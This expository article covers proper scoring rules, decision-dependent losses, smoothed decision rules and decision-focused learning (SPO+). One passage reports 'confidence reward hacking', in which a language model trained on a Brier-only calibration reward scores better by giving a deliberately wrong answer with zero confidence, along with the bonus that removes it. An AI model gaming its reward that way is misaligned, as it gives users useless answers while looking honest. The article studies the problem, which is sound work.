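# Losses that depend on decisions, and when they reward misreported forecasts

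## Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number, the score, to a stated probability based on what then happened. Weather services and forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to grade forecasters. Engineers reverse the sign and use them as losses to train statistical models. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can always maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

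That guarantee assumes that the forecaster's reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome. But people usually ask for forecasts because they have a decision to make, and that decision can also affect the reward. When it does, whether the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly depends on how the decision affects the reward.

The theory of scoring rules began in meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule under which forecasters could not gain by misreporting their beliefs. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this property, in 1956. Some statisticians treat the score as a reward to maximise, others as a penalty to minimise. Here a score is a reward, and a loss is a score with the sign reversed.

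### Proper and strictly proper

Suppose a town asks a hydrologist for the probability that its river will flood this week. The probability she holds is her belief, p. The number she gives the town is her report, r. Let x be 1 if the river floods and 0 if it does not, so that a scoring rule S pays her S(r, x). She cannot know in advance which of the two payments will come, but she can average them, weighting each by her belief:

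S(r; p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

The expected score of report r under belief p is the average score r would receive if outcomes followed p. A misreport is a report that differs from the belief. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief, no misreport has a higher expected score than the honest report r = p. It is strictly proper if every misreport has a lower one. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a misreport may have the same expected score as the honest report.

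Raw accuracy shows why the difference matters. Suppose the town reads any report of 0.5 or more as "flood", and scores a correct call 1 and a wrong one 0. If the hydrologist's belief is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.7 from any report of 0.5 or above and 0.3 from any report below. She has no reason to report 0.2, but she also has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.51 or 1. Her report tells the town only which side of 0.5 her belief lies on. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore list this "zero-one score" as proper but not strictly proper. Most influential tests of language models still grade this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the popular leaderboards and finds only one evaluation, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

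The town would make matters worse if it instead paid the hydrologist the probability she gave to whatever happened: r if the river floods and 1 − r if it does not. Her expected score would be 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. She would do best to claim certainty, so the rule is not proper at all. Gneiting and Raftery find that the version for continuous quantities, which they call the linear score, is also not proper, "despite its intuitive appeal".

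### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score and the log score are two widely used strictly proper rules. The Brier score is −(r − x)², the negative squared error. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome, which is ln r if there was a flood and ln(1 − r) if there wasn't. Both scores are zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and negative for any other forecast.

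For a belief of 0.7, the honest report and two misreports compare as follows.

| Report | Brier score if flood | Brier score if no flood | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.765 |

The expected Brier score of the report 0.9 is 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. Exaggerating raises the score slightly if there is a flood, but lowers it much more if there isn't. Misreporting by 0.2 in either direction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.04. Under the log score, overstating the probability by 0.2 lowers the expected score by about 0.154, while understating it by the same amount lowers it by about 0.082. A report of 1 has an expected Brier score of −0.3, but an expected log score of minus infinity, because the hydrologist believes there is a 30%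 chance of no flood.

### One curve behind every proper rule

All proper rules share a single form. Write G(p) for the truthful expected score, meaning what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. For the Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage found the general pattern, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous proof. Setting aside some technicalities about infinite payments, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when

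S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

for some convex function G, that is, a curve that never bends downwards. G′ is its slope; where the curve has a corner, any slope between those on the two sides will do. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, which means that it has no straight stretches.

The formula describes tangent lines. On a graph with the belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis, G is a curve. A forecaster who reports r chooses the line tangent to the curve at r. The line's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, its height at 0 is the score if it does not, and its height at p is the expected score for someone who believes p. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so no tangent is higher at p than the one that touches the curve there, which is the line the forecaster chooses by honestly reporting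 p.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows the converse, that G is convex if honesty is always best. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief. If honesty is always best, G is at each point the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

The cost of a misreport is the gap at p between the curve and the chosen tangent:

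G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

Mathematicians call this quantity a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it works out to exactly (p − r)², the squared distance between belief and report, which is where the 0.04 in the table came from. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution lies from another. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "flood" and "no flood" separately, which doubles every Brier figure. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give the cost as twice the squared distance for this reason.)

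By this formula, when G is smooth, a small misreport worsens the expected score by roughly half the curvature of G times the square of the misreport. Under the Brier score, shading a forecast by 0.01 worsens it by 0.0001. Any outside gain that grows in proportion to the misreport, however slight, will therefore outweigh the penalty if the misreport is small enough.

Where G is straight, all reports along the stretch share the same tangent, so they have the same expected score. For raw accuracy, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V with its corner at one half. A forecaster can therefore change a report without affecting its expected score, as long as it stays on the same side of one half. A decision maker's losses from acting on a forecast often produce similar curves, with straight segments that meet at corners.

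### Predictable events pay better

G, an honest forecaster's expected score, varies with the forecaster's belief. Under the Brier score, it is −0.25 at a belief of 0.5, −0.21 at 0.7, about −0.01 at 0.99 and 0 at certainty. Under the log score, the corresponding values are −0.693, −0.611, −0.056 and 0. Someone who forecasts near-certainties will therefore outscore someone who forecasts coin flips, even if both are honest and equally skilled. Chen and Waggoner accordingly interpret −G as a generalised entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. For the log score, −G is Shannon entropy.

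A designer can move the low point of G away from one half by adding a term to the score that depends only on the outcome. Adding such a term to any proper rule leaves the incentive to report honestly unchanged, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. For example, adding 1 to the Brier score whenever the event happens turns G into p², which is lowest at p = 0. But these terms only tilt G, and no tilt can make a strictly convex curve flat. Whatever the tilt, a forecaster who will learn the answer before reporting always expects a higher score than one who must report under uncertainty. Every strictly proper rule therefore offers a higher expected score for forecasting some events than others.

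Ordinarily this doesn't discourage honest forecasts. It does make forecasters harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix skill with "intrinsic predictability", since the weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. But the hydrologist has been assigned one river, so she can do nothing about the fact that she might earn more from a more predictable one.

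That changes when the forecaster can influence the event being forecast. Suppose a language model must answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is right. It then chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the Brier score is the only reward, giving that answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, earns 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for the useless answer, even though its stated confidence is honest in both cases.

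Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward permits it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid it by adding 1 for a correct answer, the same tilt as above. The model's best answer then has an expected score of 0.6² = 0.36, against 0 for the deliberate error. The bonus does not work with every proper rule. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the best answer's expected score is 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, so the deliberate error still scores higher. Tan and colleagues show that, in general, the expected score for a truthful report has to rise with the chance of being right. A forecaster whose report determines which action someone takes has a similar opportunity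 to manipulate the score, because some actions have more predictable results than others.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment (risk neutrality), has no stake in anything except the score, and does not affect the outcome.

The assumption of risk neutrality is the easiest to drop. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. The analyst reports a probability r and earns 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 for a success and 43.75 for a failure, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 0.5 instead.

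The standard correction is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. In the version in Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), the forecaster wins if the forecast's loss is below a random number. A better score gives a better chance of the same prize, so honesty is best whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. Assuming exponential utility, a standard form, Liu and Saona derive rules that pay in money for a designer who knows how risk averse the forecaster is. They also prove that money payments can do little without that knowledge. Apart from some freedom at reports of complete certainty, a rule that stays proper at every degree of risk aversion either ignores the report or pays only according to which outcome the report gave the higher probability.

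The other two assumptions are harder to replace. The usual theory assumes that experts care only about the quality of their predictions. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this "patently false" for many real uses. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine the other assumption, that predictions do not influence the events they describe. A public forecast of share prices, for example, can lead investors to buy or sell, which helps make the forecast true or false.

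### What a misreport is for a trained model

A person misreports by thinking one number and saying another, but the word needs a more careful meaning for a trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize its average loss over many examples. If the loss is strictly proper, then by a theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel present, the average is smallest only when the model's output for each input equals the true probability of the outcome given that input, except on inputs that have no chance of occurring. Large language models are a familiar case, because the cross-entropy loss used to train them on text is the log score with its sign reversed.

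A trained model misreports when the output that minimises its loss differs from the true conditional probability. This definition does not require the model to have intent or beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues state as an assumption that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to a model. Ordinary error does not count as misreporting. A model with too little data will miss the true probability under any loss, but more data should bring it closer. More data will not remove a misreport, because the misreport is what minimises the loss.

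A loss can also be unaffected by the reported confidence, as raw accuracy is. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When tested, this model's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 0.37 on average. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced the gap to 0.03. Accuracy barely changed, at 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it.

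### How a decision enters the loss

A decision can affect the forecaster's loss in three ways. First, it can determine the cost. A town's decision whether to lay sandbags doesn't change the river's level, but the hydrologist's loss is what the town pays for sandbags and flood damage. Second, the decision can bring the forecaster a reward, for instance if the sandbags would also protect her own house. Third, it can change the outcome, as when the town reads her forecast and prevents the flood by opening a spillway upstream.

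When a forecast can change the outcome, another problem arises if the town asks for several forecasts, one for each measure it might take. The town can take only one measure, so only the forecast for that measure can be checked. Boutilier rightly treats this as a separate problem from a forecaster's stake in the decision. The hydrologist could live miles from the river and still have a reason to prefer that the town pick the measure whose result she can predict best.

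## Decision losses when the action does not change the outcome

Suppose a forecaster's loss depends on someone else's decision, but the decision cannot affect the outcome. If the decision maker chooses the best action for the reported probability, using the same costs that make up the forecaster's loss, then no misreport has a lower expected loss than the honest report, though many do equally well. The honest report is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the decision maker uses different costs or responds to the forecast only gradually.

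### Why honesty survives

Suppose a commuter reads a rain forecast each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is inconvenient, which we count as a loss of 3 whether or not it rains. Getting wet is a loss of 10. If the probability of rain is p, she loses 10p on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so she should carry it when p is above 0.3. She takes the reported probability r at face value and carries the umbrella when r is above 0.3. The forecaster's loss is the same as hers.

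Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, she carries the umbrella and the loss is 3. Reports of 0.31 and 0.99 lead to the same decision and the same loss. If it reports 0.2, she leaves the umbrella at home and the average loss is 7. The forecaster cannot gain by misreporting, but it also loses nothing by a misreport that leaves her decision unchanged.

The argument works for any decision, with any number of actions. Write L(p, a) for the expected cost of action a when outcomes follow p, and a(r) for the action with the lowest expected cost if the report r is true. An honest forecaster expects a loss of L(p, a(p)), and one that reports r expects L(p, a(r)). Since a(p) is by definition the cheapest action under p,

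L(p, a(p)) ≤ L(p, a(r))

for every report r. That is the whole proof, and Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give it in much the same form. If several actions tie for cheapest, the decision maker can pick any of them, as long as she settles the choice before she sees the outcome. Chen and Waggoner call the result a revelation principle. The forecaster might as well hand over its belief, because the decision maker will then choose what the forecaster would have chosen for her. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies the same construction to epidemic forecasts, starting from a decision about how to allocate resources, and describes the resulting scores as "proper by construction".

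For the commuter, the truthful expected score G is made of two straight pieces:

G(p) = −10p for p up to 0.3, and G(p) = −3 for p above 0.3

G starts at zero when rain is impossible, falls in a straight line to −3 at p = 0.3, and then stays flat to p = 1. Each action gives one line, and G is the higher of the two at each p. As with raw accuracy, all reports on the same side of the corner have the same expected score. A report on the wrong side lowers the expected score by |10p − 3|, the gap between the two lines at the true belief p. This gap is 4 at a belief of 0.7 and 0.1 at a belief of 0.31, and it does not depend on how far past the corner the report is.

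More actions add more corners to G. Suppose the commuter could also wear a hooded coat, which costs her 1 and limits the damage from rain to 4. The coat's expected cost is 1 + 4p, so it is the best choice when p is between 1/6 and 1/2. G then has three straight pieces, and the loss gives the forecaster a reason to report which of three ranges its belief falls in. With any finite number of actions, G still has straight pieces, so the loss cannot be strictly proper.

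Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, write that maximizing the utility of decision makers always gives a forecaster an incentive to predict what it believes. This is too strong for a single decision, unless indifference counts as an incentive. A model trained only on the commuter's losses could report 0.31 on every day when she should carry the umbrella. This would not increase her losses, but other people may use the same forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, mention people deciding whether to hold a party indoors or turn off their sprinklers. A host who moves the party indoors when the chance of rain reaches 0.5 would wrongly keep it outdoors if the model reported 0.31 when the true chance was 0.7.

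### From one decision to every decision

Conversely, every proper scoring rule corresponds to some decision problem. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove this by letting the available actions be the reports. The loss from choosing action r is the loss that the scoring rule assigns to the report r. Because the rule is proper, the best action for someone with belief p is p, so the decision maker's losses reproduce the scoring rule exactly. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, state that every proper score between 0 and 1 comes from a decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, and vice versa.

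The proof is correct, but we learn little about real decisions from a problem where the only choice is which number to report. A more informative version for yes-or-no events builds scoring rules out of simple choices like the commuter's. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

Imagine a large group of people who would each lose 1 if it rained and they had no protection. Protection costs c, which differs from person to person, and each person buys it when the reported probability is above their own c. With hindsight, someone who bought protection on a dry day has wasted c. Someone who went without on a rainy day has lost 1 − c more than necessary. (The commuter's figures, multiplied by ten, are 3 and 7. Counting only avoidable costs takes 3 off her bill on every rainy day. That adjustment depends only on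 the weather, so it leaves the forecaster's incentives as they were.)

Suppose the values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a dry day, everyone with c below r has wasted c, so the average avoidable cost across everyone is r²/2. On a rainy day, everyone with c above r has lost an avoidable 1 − c, so the average is (1 − r)²/2. Each average is half the squared error in the Brier score.

This explains why the Brier score is strictly proper while the commuter's costs are not. However small a misreport is, someone's threshold c lies between the belief and the report, and that person makes the wrong choice. If the forecaster believes 0.7 and reports 0.5, only people with c between 0.5 and 0.7 change their decision. They are a fifth of the group and lose 0.1 each on average, so the overall loss is 0.02. Doubling that gives 0.04, the Brier score's penalty for a misreport of 0.2.

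*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) presents the general theorem, credited to Mark Schervish, that under mild technical conditions every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these simple decision losses. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights each threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) therefore describes log loss as giving more weight to rare decisions with serious consequences.

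Choosing between strictly proper scores is therefore partly a choice about whose decisions matter most. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency did better than Trinity College Dublin on Brier loss, with the lower score of 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's log loss was infinite, because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred, while Trinity College Dublin's was 0.587.

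A loss averaged over only some thresholds is strict only within the range of those thresholds. For example, the ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide between conservative and advanced surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from different countries would set the threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. A loss averaged over that range would reward a model for telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but not for telling a 50% risk from a 90% risk.

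Taking the worst case over decision makers instead of the average does more to undermine honest forecasting. Qiao and Zhao study U-calibration, which measures the most that any decision maker could regret following a series of forecasts instead of acting on a single fixed forecast throughout. They show that a forecaster can sometimes lower this error by misreporting. Over T forecasts, an honest forecaster's error can grow in proportion to T, while a strategic forecaster keeps its error to about the square root of T. The proof that honesty is optimal fails because the outcomes affect which decision maker fares worst, so the forecaster is no longer minimizing the expected loss for any one decision problem or any fixed mixture of them. As a result, a forecaster can sometimes lower its error by exaggerating uncertainty.

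### When the decision rule does not fit the costs

The proof requires the decision maker to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, using the same costs that score the forecaster. Suppose the commuter carries her umbrella only when the report is 0.5 or higher, perhaps because she prepares for whichever weather is more likely. The forecaster's loss still uses the costs of 3 and 10. If the forecaster believes 0.4 and reports 0.4, she leaves the umbrella at home, at an expected cost of 4. If it reports 0.6, she carries the umbrella, at a cost of 3. The loss is therefore not proper, because at every belief between 0.3 and 0.5 the forecaster can lower its expected loss by reporting 0.5 or higher.

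Whether the misreport hurts the commuter depends on whether her rule or the loss function is wrong. If 3 and 10 are her true losses, the misreport protects her from her own bad rule, although it may mislead anyone else who reads the forecast. But if carrying the umbrella is really a loss of 5 for her, then 0.5 is the right threshold and the loss function is wrong. In that case, at a belief of 0.4, the report of 0.6 leads her to carry the umbrella and lose 5, when her expected loss without it is 4.

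Medical researchers create the same mismatch when they judge a model by its accuracy at a clinical threshold. Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary surgery. Classification accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which would only make sense with a 50% threshold. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of cancer. A model that predicts 30% will probably be marked wrong for putting her in the high-risk group, while one that predicts 5% will probably be marked right for putting her in the low-risk group.

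Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the consequences with data from 894 women. ADNEX had underestimated their risks, as 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. When the researchers recalibrated the probabilities to fit the data, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and nearly all the other summary measures of classification got markedly worse. With the corrected probabilities, doctors using the 10% threshold would have caught more of the cancers and operated unnecessarily on more of the women with benign tumours. Doctors who accept that threshold would welcome the trade, even though it lowers accuracy. Net benefit, a measure that weights the two errors according to the threshold, is proper but not strictly proper.

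Training a model with a proper loss does not prevent this problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* observes that researchers often train with a proper loss and then choose the final model using a metric with a fixed threshold. If that threshold doesn't match the costs built into the metric, they may choose the model whose probabilities are further from the truth.

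*Properization* (2018) gives a general fix. Under standard conditions, a scoring rule becomes proper if each report is first replaced with the report that would score best if the original were true. In the commuter's case, a report of 0.4 would be scored as if it were 0.6. The forecaster's loss is then the loss from the action she should have taken given her report, whatever she actually did. This is possible because her umbrella has no effect on the rain, so once the day is over, anyone can work out the loss from the other choice.

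### When the decision changes gradually

A hard threshold makes gradient-based training difficult because most small changes to a forecast don't change the decision or the loss, so the gradient is usually zero. Researchers often replace the threshold with a smoothed rule, under which the probability of taking an action rises steadily with the report. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power −β times its predicted loss. A larger β makes the action with the lowest predicted loss more likely. Economists call this formula quantal response and use it to describe people who usually but not always choose the best option. Tang and colleagues use it because, under a hard rule, the amount of data needed to check whether predictions are reliable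 for decisions grows with the complexity of the outcomes, and smoothing removes that dependence.

Smoothing also destroys the incentive to be honest. Let π(r) be the probability that the commuter carries her umbrella after a report of r. If the forecaster believes p, its expected loss is

3π(r) + 10p(1 − π(r)) = 10p − (10p − 3)π(r)

The report affects the loss only through π(r), and the loss is linear in π(r). When p is above 0.3, the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by making π(r) as large as possible, so it should report 1. When p is below 0.3, it should report 0. In the simplest case, where π(r) = r, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 4.2, whereas a report of 1 lowers it to 3.

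Sharper decision rules reduce the incentive to misreport but do not remove it. Under the formula that Tang and colleagues use, with β = 1, the commuter carries her umbrella with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − 10r)). At a belief of 0.4, the expected loss is 3.27 for the honest report and 3.00 for a report of 1. A larger β narrows this gap, but the extreme report remains the best as long as π keeps rising with the report.

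This is consistent with the result about averaging over thresholds. In the large group of people buying protection, the share who act also rises steadily with the report, but the average loss is strictly proper. This is because each person who acts at a threshold of c also pays c for protection, so everyone's rule fits their own costs. The smoothed commuter behaves as though she drew a new threshold at random each morning, but her loss is always 3 for the umbrella and 10 for getting wet, so her rule fits her losses only when she draws 0.3.

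### What adding a Brier term does

One remedy is to add a strictly proper loss to the decision loss. Suppose the forecaster's total loss is (r − x)², where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, plus w times the commuter's cost. If the commuter uses the correct hard threshold of 0.3, the sum is strictly proper for any positive w, because the honest report minimizes the expected value of both parts and every misreport increases that of the first. The sum puts some weight on every threshold and an extra lump of weight on 0.3.

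*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies a version of this for classifiers. The Brier loss can give a lower loss to a forecast that favours the wrong class than to one that favours the right class. In one three-class example, the losses were 0.520 for a forecast that narrowly favoured the wrong class and 0.653 for one that favoured the right class. Adding a large enough penalty whenever the class with the highest probability is wrong corrects the ordering. Ahmadian shows that the penalized score is strictly proper if a fixed order breaks ties for the highest probability.

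The condition about ties matters. Software released with earlier work on these penalties counts a tied forecast as correct if any of the tied classes occurs. A forecaster can then avoid the penalty on a yes-or-no event by reporting 0.5. With a belief of 0.6 and a penalty of 1, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.64, while a report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The tie-breaking rule in effect picks the prediction after the outcome is known, which the proof of honesty does not allow.

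A Brier term doesn't fully repair a mismatched threshold. Suppose again that the commuter acts only on a report of at least 0.5, and the forecaster believes 0.4. Raising the report to 0.5 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss and lowers the decision part by w, so the forecaster will misreport if w exceeds 0.01. The Brier term does limit the size of the misreport, because the best misreport is now exactly 0.5, whereas without the term any report of 0.5 or more would be equally good.

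With a smoothed rule, some bias remains for any positive w, however small. The expected total loss is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)² + w[10p − (10p − 3)π(r)]

Its slope with respect to r is 2(r − p) − w(10p − 3)π′(r), where π′(r) is the rate at which the probability of carrying the umbrella rises with the report. At the best report the slope is zero, unless that report is 0 or 1, so

r − p = w(10p − 3)π′(r)/2

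The left side is the bias. On the right, w is the weight on the decision loss, and 10p − 3 is the amount the commuter expects to save by carrying the umbrella. The 2 comes from the Brier score, whose penalty for a small misreport limits how far the decision loss shifts the forecast. The bias is positive when p is above 0.3 and negative when p is below it, so the forecaster exaggerates in favor of the better decision. At exactly 0.3, both choices have the same expected loss and the bias is zero.

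With w = 0.1, the best reports are as follows.

| Belief | Expected saving from carrying | Best report if π(r) = r | Best report under the formula with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

When π(r) = r, the bias grows with the distance from 0.3. The sharper rule concentrates the bias near the threshold, because at a report of 0.7 the commuter is almost certain to carry her umbrella, so a higher report changes little. Reducing w shrinks the bias in proportion but never removes it, because the Brier score barely penalizes small misreports.

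Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive the same kind of formula for any strictly proper score whose G is smooth and has positive curvature. The bias is the weight on the outside reward times the slope of that reward, divided by the curvature of G. In their model the forecaster wants approval whatever it believes, so reports only shift upwards. The curvature is always 2 for the Brier score, while for the log score it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is at least 4 and much larger near 0 and 1. Using the log score in the example above, with π(r) = r and the same w, lowers the best report at a belief of 0.7 from 0.90 to 0.77.

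An observer who knows the set-up can sometimes undo the bias. With the Brier score, π(r) = r and w = 0.1, the best report is 1.5p − 0.15, so a report of 0.45 implies a belief of 0.4. The observer can't recover beliefs above about 0.77, which all lead to a report of 1, or beliefs below 0.1, which all lead to a report of 0. But if the commuter herself starts acting on the corrected figure, she changes π, and the forecaster's best report changes with it.

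## Training predictors on decision losses

Decision-focused learning means training a predictor on the loss from the decisions its outputs lead to. Engineers have tried it for choosing delivery routes, trading power from batteries and protecting crops from frost. An honest forecast minimises this loss if the decision rule minimises expected loss under the forecast, but many other forecasts minimise it too. Which of them a trained model produces depends on the model's limits and how much data it has. It can also depend on the substitute loss used in training because the real one is hard to train on.

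### From prediction to cost

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes the usual pipeline. Suppose a driver chooses between a main road and a back road each morning. A model takes as input what the driver knows in advance, such as the weather, and predicts the travel time on each road. An optimiser then picks the road with the shorter predicted time, which here only requires comparing two numbers. The driver takes that road, and the loss is how much longer it actually took than the faster road would have.

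Say the model predicts 25 minutes for the main road and 28 for the back road, but the true times are 30 and 20. The driver takes the main road and loses 10 minutes. (Calculating this requires a record of the time on the road not taken, which traffic sensors can provide but many other settings can't.)

Most small changes to a prediction change neither the decision nor the loss, as with the commuter's umbrella, so the training gradient is usually zero. Here the loss stays at 10 until the prediction for the back road falls below 25, then drops to zero. Averaging over many mornings with the same input doesn't help, because the driver gets the same prediction and takes the same road each time. With more actions, the possible predictions divide into regions, one for each action, and the loss changes only at the borders.

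One way around this is to smooth the optimiser. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that makes the optimiser choose a mixture of actions, which shifts gradually as the predictions change. A larger penalty makes the loss smoother but moves it further from the true loss. In an experiment on choosing items for a knapsack, this method beat two standard methods, one of which trains the predictor for accuracy.

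For the driver, one such penalty gives the same quantal response formula as for the smoothed commuter, so the loss again rewards exaggerated predictions. A driver who takes the road with the shorter predicted time will still choose correctly, but the predicted times may be very unrealistic.

### The surrogate and what it recovers

The other approach is to train on a surrogate, an easier loss that ideally has the same best prediction. The best-known surrogate comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. They call the original decision loss the SPO loss, after the paper's title, and the surrogate SPO+. Write c for the list of true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, and w\*(c) for the best action when the costs are c. If w lists how much an action uses of each road, its cost is c·w. The two losses are

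SPO = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

SPO+ = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c)

SPO+ is convex in the prediction, so training can reduce it by following its slope, and it is never smaller than the SPO loss. For the driver, let s be the minutes the back road really saves and D the predicted saving. SPO+ is the larger of 0 and s − 2D when the back road is faster, and the larger of 0 and 2D − s when the main road is faster. In the example, s is 10 and D is −3, so SPO+ is 16. Each extra minute of predicted saving lowers it by 2, until it reaches zero at D = 5.

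The true saving varies from morning to morning, so training minimises an average. When D is positive, raising it slightly lowers the loss on mornings when the back road saves more than 2D, and raises the loss on mornings when the back road is slower. The average is lowest where the two groups are equally common:

P(s > 2D) = P(s < 0)

If the savings are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the solution is the mean, since zero and twice the mean are equally far from it. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove more generally that the mean cost is the only minimiser of the average SPO+ loss if the cost distribution is symmetric around its mean and has positive density everywhere, and only one action is best at the mean cost.

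When costs are skewed, minimizing the SPO+ surrogate can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the back road saves 5 minutes on four mornings out of five, but on the fifth an accident makes it 40 minutes slower. It is 4 minutes slower on average, so the driver should take the main road. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest at a predicted saving of 2.5 minutes, where it is 9, compared with 16.8 at the true mean, so a model trained on it would send the driver down the back road. The SPO loss itself does not have this flaw, because it is proper. Elmachtoub and Grigas give other counterexamples, which show that neither symmetry nor a continuous distribution is enough on its own to guarantee that the surrogate leads to the right action. For cases where the surrogate does work, *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) bounds how much decision loss can remain when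 the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

Even under ideal conditions, SPO+ recovers only the mean of an outcome, not its distribution. For a yes-or-no event the mean is enough, because the mean of a variable that is 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. For travel times, the mean can leave out information a driver needs. A road that always takes 20 minutes has the same mean as one that takes 10 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes otherwise. A driver who wants the lowest average time needs only the mean, but a driver with a train to catch also needs to know how likely a long trip is.

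Liu explains that the mean is enough for the decision only when costs are linear in the uncertain quantity. A baker who pays 2 for each loaf and loses 10 for each customer who leaves without one should bake enough to meet demand on 80% of days. The best single number for this decision is therefore the 80th percentile of demand, and anyone who mistook it for the expected demand would usually order too much flour.

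### Forecasts that only have to pick the right action

The plain SPO loss barely constrains the predictions. Multiplying every predicted travel time by ten leaves the driver's choice and the loss unchanged. A model could also predict zero for every road, so that all of them tie. If the loss then counted the road that was actually fastest, the model would get a perfect score without learning anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the driver takes the slowest of the tied roads.

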